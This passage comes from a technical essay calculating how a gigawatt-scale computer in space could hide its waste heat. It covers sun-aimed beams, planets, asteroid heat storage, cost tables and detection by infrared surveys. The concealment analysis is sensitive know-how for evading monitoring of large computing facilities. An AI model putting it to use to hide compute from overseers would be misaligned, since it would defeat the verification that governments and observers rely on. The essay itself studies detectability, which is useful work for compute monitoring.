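A narrower beam makes the problem worse. The Sun's disc extends only 0.27° to each side of its centre, so optics that confined the beam to the disc would also concentrate sunlight onto the radiator 46,000 times. The radiator would receive 63 million watts per square metre, as much as the Sun's own surface emits, and would heat toward 5,772 K. *The Concentration Limit for Solar Cells Based on Entropy Production* (2012) explains that the second law allows no stronger concentration.

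Moving away from the Sun does not help either. At a distance of R astronomical units, sunlight is weaker by a factor of R², and the radiator receives 1,361 / (R sin θ)² watts per square metre. R sin θ is the distance r at which the edge of the beam passes the Sun. For a black radiator at 330 K, therefore,

sunlight received / heat emitted = (1.42 AU / r)²

For the 10° cone at Earth's distance, r is 0.174 AU and the ratio is 67. A computer ten times farther away could cover the same region around the Sun with a beam ten times narrower, but the ratio would still be 67. To break even, the beam has to cover everything within 1.42 AU of the Sun, including Earth and every telescope near it.

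A hotter radiator, at 1,200 K, could shed heat through the 10° cone because it would emit about 118,000 watts per square metre and receive 45,000. But an ideal heat pump would need 2.6 GW of work to raise 1 GW of chip heat to that temperature.

The Sun is too hot to be a good target for waste heat, but a cold object of the same size would be an excellent one. In *Life under a black sun*, Opatrný, Richterek and Bakala (2016) imagined a planet that sends its waste heat into a black hole. They assumed lenses or mirrors that project an image of the sky onto the ground, so that each patch of ground exchanges heat only with the matching patch of sky. If the black hole looked as large as the Sun does from Earth, a planet of Earth's size could send all its waste heat there from about 2,760 square km, but the solar system has no such object.

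### Reflective coatings, masks and one-way surfaces

Sunlight and the computer's heat have mostly different wavelengths, so a selective coating might solve the problem. Only about 0.5% of the Sun's power lies beyond 5 micrometres, while a surface at 330 K emits 98% of its heat there. A perfect coating would reflect all the shorter wavelengths and emit all the longer ones. In the 10° cone, it would absorb about 240 watts per square metre and emit 660, so it could cool the computer.

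To break even, the coating's solar absorptance (the fraction of sunlight it absorbs) must be below 1.5%. Silver, used in many reflective spacecraft coatings, absorbs about 2%, according to the figure DampOctopus settled on for the mirrored warship. The cone's mirrors have the same problem as the radiator. For 1 GW of heat, the cone needs an opening of 49 square km, through which 67 GW of sunlight enters. At 2%, silver mirrors would absorb 1.3 GW of that sunlight, more than the heat the owner set out to hide.

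Even a perfect coating fails if the beam is too narrow, because the Sun is brighter than a 330 K surface at every wavelength. At 10 micrometres the Sun is about 270 times brighter, so the radiator gains heat at that wavelength if the Sun fills more than 1/270 of the beam.

The owner could also mask out the Sun's disc. With optics like those of Opatrný and colleagues, the Sun's image would cover only 1/1,400 of the radiator behind a 10° cone. A small mirror there could send the sunlight back, and the rest of the radiator would face dark sky. This is thermodynamically sound, but the heat would pass around the Sun and out the other side instead of going into it. Telescopes on the far side would still have to point close to the Sun to see the computer, which would help the owner. On the near side, a telescope in Venus's orbit would cross the beam about once every 19 months. Each crossing would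 take 13 days, during which the computer would be in the part of the sky that is easiest to observe.

The mask must also handle the 67 GW of sunlight, most of which a shade placed toward the Sun could keep out of the cone. A shade that blocked only the innermost 2° of the beam would be 9 km wide and about 130 km in front of the opening. It would intercept nearly 90 GW, and if it absorbed 2% of that, it would radiate 1.8 GW in plain view.

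Another option is a surface that emits better in a given direction than it absorbs from that direction. Kirchhoff's law states that a surface emits exactly as well as it absorbs at the same wavelength, angle and polarisation. Zhang, Kalantari Dehaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Observation of Strong Nonreciprocal Thermal Emission*, point out that thermodynamics does not require this. The law follows from reciprocity, the rule that light travels equally well both ways along a path, and a magnetic field can break reciprocity. They stacked five thin layers of a semiconductor on gold, heated the sample to 540 K and applied a field of 5 tesla. At a wavelength of 21.6 micrometres and an angle of 55°, the emissivity exceeded the absorptivity by 0.43, where the largest possible difference is 1.

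A surface at 330 K cannot emit only toward the Sun while absorbing nothing from that direction, because this would move heat to a body at 5,772 K without any work, which the second law forbids. In *Perfect Heat Rectification and Circulation with Nonreciprocal Radiative Surfaces*, Ghalekohneh and Zhao (2025) explain how one-way surfaces can obey this law. They simulated a triangle of three such surfaces, in which heat passes from the first to the second, from the second to the third, and from the third back to the first. If all three have the same temperature, heat keeps circulating, but each surface receives exactly as much as it gives up. With only two bodies, the light has nowhere else to go, so one-way optics cannot make the colder body lose heat to the hotter one.

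A computer facing the Sun can also use a third body, the dark sky. Optics could send the computer's heat to the Sun, sunlight to the dark sky, and the sky's faint glow to the computer. The second law permits this because the large flow of heat from the Sun to the sky more than offsets the small flow from the computer to the Sun. The owner would then have to send 67 GW of sunlight into another part of the sky as a bright, visible beam. A beam that fell only on the Sun's disc would need an opening of about 69,000 square km and would divert 94 trillion watts of sunlight.

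Engineers study such optics mainly for the opposite purpose, to get more work out of sunlight. *Thermodynamic Limits of Energy Harvesting from Outgoing Thermal Radiation* (Buddhiraju, Santhanam and Fan, 2017) analyses a design in which sunlight heats an absorber, and a circulator (a one-way junction for light) sends the absorber's glow to a second, cooler absorber instead of back to the Sun. Only the last and coolest absorber radiates toward the Sun, and the machine as a whole takes in far more heat than it sends back. The limit on efficiency rises from 85.4% with one absorber to 93.3% with an endless chain, and *Photonic Maxwells demon as an energy resource* (2026) gives about 90% for two.

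Stronger one-way effects are possible if the surface's properties change rapidly over time. *A generalized Kirchhoff's law of thermal radiation for Floquet media* (2026) calculates that such a surface could emit strongly at one frequency while absorbing nothing at that frequency from any direction. The changes shift light from one frequency to another, and whatever drives them can do work on the light. Such a device could therefore act as a heat pump, which needs power to run.

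### Aiming at a planet

A planet is much colder than the Sun, so a radiator can shed heat toward it. However, the radiator also absorbs heat emitted by the planet and sunlight reflected from it. The table shows how much heat a black radiator at 330 K loses when one body fills its whole beam.

| What fills the beam | Returned per square metre of radiator | Net loss per square metre |
|---|---|---|
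| Dark sky | almost nothing | 672 W |
| Jupiter, radiating like a surface at 124 K | 13 W | 659 W |
| Earth's night side, radiating like a surface at 255 K | 240 W | 432 W |
| Earth under the noon Sun | about 650 W | about 25 W |
| The Sun | 63 million W | none: it gains heat |

A radiator facing Earth's night side sheds heat at about two-thirds of its normal rate, so a 1 GW computer would need 2.3 square km of radiator instead of 1.5. Over the day side, a black radiator would barely cool. A coating that reflected sunlight would recover most of the loss, and it would not need to reflect nearly as well as one facing the Sun, because Earth scatters the light it reflects over a wide range of directions.

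The opening must be larger in higher orbits. At a height of 500 km, Earth fills so much of the view that a flat panel facing down sends 86% of its heat to the planet without mirrors. From geosynchronous orbit, Earth is about 17° across, and the opening for 1 GW grows to 100 square km. At the Moon's distance, the opening would be over 8,000 square km.

Earth is nevertheless a poor target, because it has more telescopes than anywhere else. If a computer in geosynchronous orbit spread 1 GW over the whole of Earth's disc, each square metre of ground would receive about 8 millionths of a watt, roughly a third of it at wavelengths between 8 and 13 micrometres. *Infrared Monitoring of Nuclear Power in Space* describes an Air Force telescope on Maui. The signal in that band would be about 50 million times that telescope's noise in a one-second measurement.

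A planet without observers is a better choice. Jupiter returns only 2% of the heat, and it already radiates about 8 × 10¹⁷ watts, so another gigawatt would add about one part in 800 million. The planet would absorb most of the beam and reradiate it in all directions, mixed with its own heat. With a flat panel in low orbit, 14% of the heat would still miss the planet, and a distant observer would see the panel's hot face each time the computer came out from behind it. Mirrors could narrow the beam, but like any directional radiator, they would leak some heat.

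### A planet as background and as screen

A planet's glow also helps hide a computer close to it. Hafemeister judged it difficult for a satellite in geosynchronous orbit to detect power sources below it, because of Earth's infrared emission and reflected sunlight. Military satellites there could already detect the 100 MW exhaust plumes of large rockets, and a study group of the American Physical Society estimated that they could detect a 2 MW upper stage. But burning fuel glows at particular wavelengths, which makes a plume easier to detect than plain heat. Hafemeister thought an observer in geosynchronous orbit could also detect a 2.4 MW reactor, but that it would not be worth the effort because other methods were much easier.

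A reactor radiating at 800 K stands out against the ground much more than a computer does. A spherical 1 MW computer at 300 K would be 26 metres across. If it were in low orbit, a 1.6-metre telescope in geosynchronous orbit would blur it over a patch of ground about 270 metres wide. The computer would cover 1% of that patch and be slightly warmer than the ground behind it, so the patch would look about 0.15 K warmer. Over high cloud at 220 K, the difference would be about 1.5 K. Hafemeister put the accuracy of temperature measurements of Earth from space at about 1 K.

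The computer's motion would help an observer distinguish it from the ground. A 1 GW computer would be 830 metres across and fill several patches by itself, so its heat could not blend with the ground's within a single patch.

Earth's glow also hinders observers much farther away. From 1 AU, a computer 500 km above the ground appears less than one arcsecond from the edge of Earth, which emits 120 million times as much heat as a 1 GW machine. A telescope would have great difficulty separating the two. But observers on the ground see the computer against the sky, so Earth's glow doesn't hide it from them.

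A planet can also block the view entirely. In "The Hot Equations", Burnside allows that a ship in low orbit can hide behind Earth, but for at most about 15 minutes. Will's Commonplace Book objects that an observer on Mars or Ceres would lose sight of the ship for almost half of each orbit. The actual figure for an orbit 500 km high is about 38%, or 36 of 95 minutes, if the observer lies in the plane of the orbit. The commenter Matt Picio answered that even 45 minutes is too short to matter in a war.

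A computer could store its heat during the 59 minutes when the distant observer could see it, then radiate it while behind the planet. Storing the heat from 1 GW for that long would take about 11,000 tonnes of melting ice, which the radiator could refreeze on each orbit by running at 2.6 times the computer's steady power. Unlike the other schemes for choosing when to radiate, this one doesn't require knowing the telescope's schedule. But it works only against observers on one side of the planet. An observer on the opposite side would see all of the heat, at the higher power.

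### Heat inside an asteroid

An asteroid hides a machine's shape as well as its heat. One commenter on Will's blog called an asteroid "a nice heat sink", and *Colder Wars*, an essay on interstellar war, suggests that lasers dug into an asteroid could use it for cooling "to some degree". Neither says how much heat an asteroid could absorb.

Consider a dark asteroid 10 km across, at 2.5 AU from the Sun. Averaged over its whole surface, it absorbs about 52 watts of sunlight per square metre, 16 GW in all, and its mean temperature is about 174 K. If a 1 GW computer inside it released its heat evenly over the surface, it would add 3.2 watts per square metre. The new temperature follows from the fourth-power law:

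174 K × (55 / 52)^¼ ≈ 176.5 K

That is a rise of less than 3 K. A computer using 1 TW (a trillion watts) would add 3,200 watts per square metre and heat the surface to about 490 K, a temperature no observer could attribute to sunlight.

The asteroid's size matters a great deal because its surface area grows with the square of its diameter and the amount of rock grows with the cube. The last column of the table shows how long the rock could absorb the heat of a 1 GW computer before warming by 100 K throughout, assuming a density of two tonnes per cubic metre and a heat capacity of 800 joules per kilogram per kelvin.

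| Diameter at 2.5 AU | Sunlight absorbed | Mean surface warming from 1 GW | Storage time for 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 0.16 GW | 110 K | 2.7 years |
| 10 km | 16 GW | 2.6 K | 2,600 years |
| 100 km | 1,600 GW | 0.03 K | 2.6 million years |

To notice the extra heat, an observer has to know how bright the asteroid should be. That depends on its size, darkness, spin and surface, which astronomers often have to infer partly from the same heat measurements. *Validation of the Survey Simulator tool for the NEO Surveyor mission* (2023) tests the mission's predicted brightnesses against data from WISE's asteroid programme, which measured the heat of more than 150,000 asteroids in 2010. Observers can therefore compare a suspect asteroid with many ordinary ones, although each is slightly different.

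The sunlit side, which telescopes near Earth see, would change very little. At noon the ground already absorbs about 207 watts per square metre, so another 3.2 would warm it by less than 1 K. At 8 micrometres, in NEO Surveyor's main band, the whole disc would brighten by about 4%. Mainzer and colleagues say the telescope's brightness measurements must be accurate to 7%, and they expect its calibration to be better than 4%. An asteroid with a 2% larger diameter and no added heat would also be about 4% brighter.

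NEO Surveyor's second band, at 4 to 5.2 micrometres, allows a check on temperature that does not depend on the asteroid's size. The computer would change the ratio between the two bands by only about 2%, also too little to be convincing. A 10 GW computer would change the ratio by up to a fifth, enough for the asteroid to begin to look odd.

The computer's heat is easier to detect on the night side, where no sunlight masks it. If the ground would normally cool to 100 K at night, the extra 3.2 watts per square metre would keep it at about 112 K and double its brightness at 20 micrometres. Telescopes near Earth would see little of the night side, because an asteroid at 2.5 AU never reaches a phase angle above 24° and so always appears as a nearly full disc. The observer would need a telescope beyond the asteroid or a spacecraft that visited it.

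All of this assumes that the owner spreads the heat over 314 square km of ground. An ordinary 330 K radiator laid on the surface would take up only 1.5 square km. When it faced an observer, it would brighten the asteroid by about 15% at 10 micrometres, which the observer might attribute to an irregular shape. At 4.6 micrometres it would roughly double the brightness once per rotation, which NEO Surveyor could detect. Cooler radiators spread over more ground would be harder to find.

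A computer powered by solar panels on the asteroid's surface would add no heat, since the asteroid would have absorbed that sunlight anyway. To supply 1 GW, panels that turned 20% of the light into electricity would need to cover nearly a third of the sunlit disc. They would also have to look like dark rock at every wavelength. But the heat would come out in different places and at different times of day than it naturally would, so the night side would still be too warm.

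### Storing the heat in the rock

The owner could avoid warming the surface by storing the heat in the interior. The rock in a 10 km asteroid starts at about 174 K. Even after warming by 100 K, it would be colder than the chips, so heat would flow into it without a heat pump. The asteroid contains about a trillion tonnes of rock, about 11,000 times the mass of ice that a 1 GW computer would melt in a year.

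But rock conducts heat slowly. Heat spreads only about 6 metres through solid rock in a year, and less through loose rubble. To use the whole interior, the owner would have to run coolant through pipes no more than about 200 metres apart, with a total length of roughly 13,000 km. Drilling the tunnels would be a vast project, and an observer might well notice the work.

The slow conduction has the advantage of insulating the surface. If the pipes stopped 500 metres below the ground, heat would take thousands of years to cross the outer layer. The rock beneath that layer could hold about 1,900 years of heat, and during that time the surface would stay at its natural temperature, day and night. On these figures, a computer inside a large asteroid could meet the definition of thermally hidden at 1 GW, wherever the telescopes were. Its power would have to come from a reactor whose waste heat also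 went into the rock. With a 30% efficient reactor, the 1,900 years would shrink to about 580.

### The Moon and the giant planets

The Moon absorbs about 11,000 times as much sunlight as a 1 TW computer would emit, so measuring the Moon's total heat would not expose the computer. But the Moon is also much easier to inspect closely. If a 1 GW computer released its heat over 100 square km of ground, that area would be nearly 30 K too warm at night, when the surface is normally at about 100 K, and a thermal camera in lunar orbit would find it. Burying the heat works better. Underground rock near the Moon's equator is at about 250 K, and each cubic kilometre could hold three or four years of heat from a 1 GW computer while warming by 50 K. The far side is also hidden from Earth, although telescopes elsewhere in space could see it.

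Gas would carry heat away from a computer floating in a giant planet's atmosphere, as air does on Earth, and mix it with the surroundings before it reached space. From 5 AU away, Webb's measuring circle at 10 micrometres covers a patch of Jupiter about 3,000 km wide, which emits around 100 trillion watts. A gigawatt would raise that by one part in 100,000, far less than the variation between Jupiter's cloud bands. The owner would have to supply the machine with power beneath the clouds and keep it afloat in hydrogen, where no lighter gas exists to fill an ordinary balloon.

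## How large a computer could hide, and what else would give it away

Several companies plan to put large computers in orbit. None of them is trying to hide, so their plans show what a data centre in space would weigh and how visible it would be before anyone paid for concealment. (Figures in this section without a named source are calculated here, some of them from standard astronomical values.)

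### Orbital data centres in late 2026

SpaceX has the largest plan. On 30 January 2026 it applied to launch up to a million data-centre satellites, according to a notice from the FCC (2026), the US communications regulator. The FCC approved the plan on 25 November. Smith (2026), in *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*, reports that SpaceX must launch the first satellite by November 2033, half of them by 2038 and the rest by 2040. Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, reports that they will orbit at altitudes of 500 to 1,002 km.

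The first model, AI1, is 70 metres wide and supplies its processors with an average of 120 kW, according to SpaceX's *Starmind* page. The International Space Station's solar panels produce slightly less, about 100 kW (Michigan Public, 2026). A 1 GW computer would need about 8,300 AI1 satellites. SpaceX says production could start in late 2027, and on 1 December 2026 Nvidia presented a version of its Vera Rubin computing platform redesigned for space with SpaceX's help (Jewett, 2026, *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX*).

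The other projects are much smaller:

- Google launched a prototype for its Project Suncatcher on 1 October 2026. It has four AI chips and about a kilowatt of solar power, and Google plans to launch two more satellites in 2027 (Rojas (2026), in *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*). Blue Origin is to launch a larger group in early 2029, each with about as much computing capacity as one data-centre rack, according to EconoTimes' *Google Selects Blue Origin for 2029 Orbital AI Satellite Launch* (2026).
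- Starcloud, an American startup, launched a 60 kg satellite with one Nvidia H100 chip in 2025. It hopes eventually to attach modules of about 40 MW each to a central spine. In August 2026 it raised another $250 million at a valuation of $2.3 billion (Jewett (2026), in *Starcloud Adds $250M to Series A at a $2.3B Valuation*).
- China's Three-Body Computing Constellation had 12 working satellites by May 2026 and had run an Alibaba language model in orbit. NSDPI's *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026) describes it as part of a broader military and intelligence strategy.

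The details about Starcloud's hardware and the Chinese satellites come from *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (May 2026), a study by the research organisation Forethought. Forethought concluded that orbital data centres probably won't provide a meaningful share of the world's computing before 2030, and that their cost depends almost entirely on whether SpaceX can reuse its Starship rocket. At the time, SpaceX had recovered only the lower stage. In November it caught the upper stage after an orbital flight for the first time (Jewett 2026, *SpaceX Catches Starship In Landing After Orbital Flight for First Time*).

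### How much an ordinary radiator weighs

Forethought considers cooling "more tractable than commonly assumed". It proposes pumping coolant through carbon-fibre panels painted white on both faces. At 20 °C, each square metre of panel would shed 633 watts and weigh 3.6 kg with its plumbing, or about 175 watts per kilogram. Radiators on the International Space Station shed about 13 watts per kilogram, partly because they run much colder. With thinner panels at 40 °C, Forethought's design would shed about 360.

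A 1 GW computer would therefore need about 5,700 tonnes of radiator, or 2,800 tonnes in the more optimistic case. With the space station's technology, it would need 77,000 tonnes.

The estimate is slightly optimistic because Forethought's formula assumes that the paint absorbs the same share of Earth's infrared as it does of sunlight, 9%. Paint that emits 92% as much infrared as a blackbody also absorbs about 92% of the infrared that reaches it. Correcting this lowers the output at 20 °C by about 8% and raises the mass needed for 1 GW to about 6,200 tonnes.

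Others are less confident. The US Congress's audit office, GAO, says in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026) that cooling on this scale is unproven and that large data centres would need bigger solar arrays than anyone has yet launched. In a commentary for the Brookings Institution, *Orbital data centers’ feasibility gap is a governance risk*, Tokos (2026) doubts that the idea is scientifically feasible and cites a calculation that one orbital data centre would need 2.15 million square feet of radiators.

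That area is only 0.2 square km. At Forethought's 633 watts per square metre, it would shed about 126 MW. This is roughly the area a data centre of that power should need, so it isn't evidence that cooling is impossible. The GAO's point is stronger, because nobody has flown radiators like the ones Forethought describes. Google's prototype can run its four chips for only 15 minutes at a time because of heat, and its radiators are among its heaviest parts.

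SpaceX is relying on warmer radiators. TechSpot reports that AI1 has up to 110 square metres of them. To shed 120 kW from both faces, they would have to be at about 50 °C or slightly more, which Forethought thinks chips can tolerate.

### How visible these satellites would be

Forethought says that orbital data centres would be "unusually easy to observe and destroy" with anti-satellite weapons, but doesn't calculate how easy they would be to observe. The size of AI1's solar panels allows an estimate. A commenter on Tom's Hardware used SpaceX's figures to put their area at about 600 square metres. Panels that size would absorb roughly 0.7 MW of sunlight, and the satellite would have to radiate all of it. The Air Force telescope on Maui, as it was in 1989, could have detected that much heat at 5 sigma in one second from about 270,000 km away, and AI1 will orbit no higher than 1,002 km.

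More sensors are also coming. In November 2026 the defence company Anduril said that it built its first satellite, launched in July, to demonstrate monitoring other objects in orbit (Biesecker (2026), in *First Anduril Satellite On Orbit is for Space Domain Awareness*). The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, wants operators of orbital data centres to publish the number and orbits of their satellites.

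A secret computer in low orbit would be better disguised as an ordinary satellite than made to look cold. If SpaceX completes its constellation, there will be a million warm satellites of similar size, and observers could not tell from a satellite's heat what it is computing, or whether it is computing at all. Haaheim made the same argument about warships among freighters. The disguise would hide the computer's purpose but not its heat, so the computer would not meet the definition of thermally hidden.

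### The price of concealment at 1 GW

The next table compares the ordinary radiator with what each hiding method adds. It uses Forethought's middle estimate for a reusable Starship of 150 tonnes per flight at $100 per kilogram. That price is for low orbit, and reaching a remote hiding place would cost more. "Film" means bare sheet at 5 grams per square metre, the lightest material considered in the section on thermodynamics. "Panel" means Forethought's carbon-fibre construction, with plumbing for the radiators but not the mirrors.

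| Equipment for 1 GW | Size | Mass | Starship flights | Launch cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary radiator at 20 °C | 1.6 sq km | 5,700 tonnes | 38 | $0.6 billion |
| Mirrors for a beam covering 1% of the sky, film | 260 sq km | 1,300 tonnes | 9 | $0.1 billion |
| The same mirrors, panel | 260 sq km | 420,000 tonnes | 2,800 | $42 billion |
| Cold radiator at 30 K, film | 11,000 sq km | 54,000 tonnes | 360 | $5.4 billion |
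| The same radiator, panel | 11,000 sq km | 39 million tonnes | 260,000 | $3.9 trillion |
| Hydrogen coolant for one year | | 8 million tonnes | 53,000 | $800 billion |
| Pipes inside a 10 km asteroid, at an assumed 10 kg per metre | 13,000 km | 130,000 tonnes | 870 | $13 billion |

For comparison, Forethought estimates that an unconcealed 1 GW data centre in orbit would cost about $35 billion over five years, most of it for chips.

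Cooling with hydrogen is not workable at this scale, because a supply weighing as much as the ordinary radiator would last only about six hours. The same weight of ice would last half an hour.

The prices for mirrors and cold radiators depend on how much structure they need. Film alone would not hold the shape of a mirrored cone, and a cold radiator needs some way to carry heat to every part of its surface. The true masses must lie between the film and panel figures. Even at the upper end, the mirrors would roughly double the cost of the computer, which a determined government could afford. Leakage is a bigger obstacle than mass for directional radiators, because nobody has shown that mirrors can keep 99% of the heat in the beam.

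### Sunlight, or a reactor instead

Forethought assumes solar cells that convert 20% of sunlight into electricity. Near Earth, a 1 GW computer would need 3.7 square km of them before other losses, or about 3 square km if they were 25% efficient.

Besides giving off 4 GW of heat, the panels would reflect sunlight. If the larger array faced an observer and scattered 5% of the light evenly, it would look as bright as a dark asteroid 2.2 km across. Astronomers have already found most near-Earth asteroids that large, so they would probably find the array too.

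Smooth panels would be less conspicuous. A flat, glassy surface facing the Sun sends most of the light it reflects straight back toward the Sun, where there are few telescopes. If the panels scattered only 0.5% in other directions, they would look like a 700-metre asteroid. An owner could also keep the panels between Earth and the Sun, so that observers on Earth saw only their dark side. These measures are difficult in low orbit, where ground observers see satellites from many angles. Smith reports that the American Astronomical Society objected to SpaceX's constellation on behalf of optical and infrared astronomy, but the FCC ruled that effects on astronomy were outside its jurisdiction.

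Distance helps more, because sunlight weakens both on its way out to the object and on its way back. For an object far from the Sun, reflected brightness therefore falls with the fourth power of distance. A 100 km film at 120 AU that scattered 5% of sunlight would have a magnitude of about 29, roughly 80 times too faint for the Rubin Observatory to detect in a single exposure.

A reactor would remove the need for panels. It produces waste heat, but a spacecraft with a 30% efficient reactor supplying 1 GW would give off 3.3 GW in total, a third less than the 5 GW from the solar-powered version. All of the reactor's heat also comes from one compact place, so the owner can put it into a beam or into rock. The fuel is light too, because the reactor would split only about 1.3 tonnes of uranium a year.

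A reactor as inefficient as the SP-100 would bring the total to 25 GW, which would remove this advantage. Any reactor would also give off gamma rays.

### Blocked stars, radar and data links

A cold, dark object still blocks the light of stars behind it, but this is unlikely to give away a 1 GW computer. A solar array 2 km wide at a distance of 1 AU would cast a shadow about 2 km wide on Earth, and the shadow would pass any one telescope in less than a tenth of a second. The array would block one of the nearly two billion stars in the catalogue of Europe's Gaia satellite perhaps ten times a year, as seen from a given site. To catch these events, observers would have to record all those stars many times a second. The 100 km film at 120 AU would block a catalogued star about once in 25 years at a given site.

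At 1 TW the film would be 3,300 km wide, nearly as wide as the Moon. It would block a star for almost two minutes about once a year, and a survey that photographed large areas of sky every minute might detect this.

Radar is a serious threat only at short range. Its signal travels out and back, so the echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, and a tenfold increase in range takes 10,000 times the power. Crary thought that a ship's radar could detect another ship from 200 to 1,000 km. The same radar could detect an array with some 3,700 times the area of Crary's 1,000-square-metre example from about eight times as far. Astronomers' largest radars can get echoes from asteroids tens of millions of km away, but astronomers first need a telescope to find out where to point them.

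Data links are easier to hide than heat because a laser beam is narrow. An infrared laser sent through a 10 cm lens would be about 5,000 km wide after travelling 1 AU, covering about one ten-billionth of the sky, compared with 1% for the beam of heat discussed earlier. An eavesdropper would have to be inside the beam. The receiver is a weaker point, since somebody has to operate it and its location may be known. Forethought calls the ground stations of an orbital data centre the weak link in its cyber security, and they would be a weak link in its secrecy for similar reasons.

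How well a computer could hide depends heavily on how often its owner needs to communicate with it. AI1 is meant to serve customers continuously through SpaceX's Starlink satellites. A computer working on one long problem could take its data with it and send back an answer years later.

### Building it in secret

People would notice the launches and hardware purchases needed for a large computer long before it reached its hiding place. At the 70 kW per ton of satellite that SpaceX claims for AI1, a 1 GW computer would weigh about 14,000 tonnes and need about 95 Starship flights. Forethought's figures imply about 290 flights. As of May 2026, the US had approved sites for only 145 Starship launches a year, and Forethought considered Starship the only rocket on track to carry such a load cheaply. The owner would also have to buy about $26 billion worth of computing hardware.

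Observers could then follow the shipments. An owner might hide the computer's final location, but could hardly hide that somebody had sent 1 GW of computing into space. Building the computer from asteroid material would avoid the launches, but would need industry that doesn't exist.

A remote, self-contained computer with a reactor could reflect little sunlight, stay out of radar range, rarely block a star and keep its laser switched off, but the computer and reactor would still give off heat, and their construction would leave a record. The computer would also wear out. Forethought expects about 9% of chips in orbit to fail each year, based on failures in a large data centre on Earth. At that rate, without repairs, 62% would still work after five years, 39% after ten and 15% after twenty. Without spare parts or robots to fit them, a computer inside an asteroid would stop working long before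 the rock had absorbed all the heat it could.

### Splitting one computer into many

The owner could divide the computer among many small satellites. If 1,000 satellites share 1 GW equally, a telescope has to be about 32 times closer to detect any one of them than to detect a single 1 GW computer. The volume of space from which it could do so shrinks by a factor of about 32,000. There are 1,000 such volumes, so the total volume shrinks by a factor of about 32. If sensors were spread evenly through space, the expected number of detections would fall by the same factor.

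The benefit disappears if the sensors and satellites all lie in a thin layer, such as the plane of the planets. Detection then depends on area instead of volume, and the area where sensors could detect each satellite shrinks by the same factor as the number of satellites grows. Secrecy also suffers if finding one satellite reveals the whole project. If each of 1,000 satellites independently had a 0.1% chance of discovery, the chance that observers would find at least one would be 63%.

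Splitting the computer into smaller satellites works better against a few telescopes near Earth. NEO Surveyor could detect a 1 GW computer out to at least 4 AU, but its limit for a 1 MW satellite is only 0.13 to 0.21 AU. An owner could choose orbits that kept all the satellites beyond that limit.

However, the satellites would have to be far apart. NEO Surveyor's pixels are 3 arcseconds wide, or about 2,200 km at a distance of 1 AU, and a cluster smaller than that would blur into a single point with the brightness of the whole computer. Google's Suncatcher design keeps satellites within about a kilometre of each other to allow faster laser links, which Forethought reports might carry 1 to 2 trillion bits per second between each pair. Today's commercial links over thousands of kilometres carry 1 to 100 billion bits per second.

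Splitting the computer among satellites limits what it can do. Training a large AI model requires thousands of chips to exchange results at every step, and Forethought doubts that satellites could manage this even in a tight cluster. Answering separate questions with a trained model requires much less communication, so widely spaced satellites could do that. Each satellite would still need at least one communication link, and if a laser beam spreads wider than its receiver, some of the light continues past it into space.

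### Which methods work at which scale

The last table gives total heat, including heat from the power source. With 20% efficient solar panels, a spacecraft that emits 1 GW has 200 MW for its chips, and with a 30% efficient reactor it has 300 MW. The nearest telescope is 1 AU away unless the table lists another distance. "Surveys" means infrared surveys like those of WISE and NEO Surveyor, and "Webb" means a 10,000-second observation by a telescope already pointing at the right place. The durations don't account for chip failures, and the entries for coolant and asteroids apply only if neither sunlight nor construction work gives the computer away.

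| Method | 1 kW | 1 MW | 1 GW | 1 TW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 300 K radiator | Hidden from surveys and Webb, indefinitely | Hidden from surveys indefinitely, but not from Webb | Not hidden | Not hidden |
| The same, in the blind zone near the Sun | Hidden from infrared telescopes near Earth, indefinitely | Hidden from infrared telescopes near Earth, indefinitely | Hidden from the same telescopes, but visible-light searches could find it within years | Not hidden: a sphere 26 km wide would reflect too much sunlight |
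| 30 K film at 120 AU | Hidden from all present telescopes, indefinitely | Hidden from all present telescopes, indefinitely | Hidden from present surveys, indefinitely | Not hidden from visible-light surveys if it scatters 5% of sunlight |
| Beam covering 1% of the sky, with 1% leakage | Hidden outside the beam, until a telescope enters it | Hidden from surveys and Webb outside the beam, until a telescope enters it | Hidden from surveys outside the beam, but not from Webb | Not hidden |
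| 1,000 tonnes of hydrogen, warmed to 300 K | Hidden in all directions for 125 years | 45 days | 65 minutes | 4 seconds |
| Heat stored inside a 10 km asteroid | Hidden from everyone, for longer than any machine would last | The same | Hidden from everyone for about 1,900 years | Two years in theory, but needs about 13 million km of pipe |
| Separate 1 MW satellites, thousands of km apart | Does not apply | Does not apply | Hidden from surveys more than 0.2 AU away; about one Webb image in 64,000 would include a satellite | Not hidden: about one Webb image in 64 would include a satellite |
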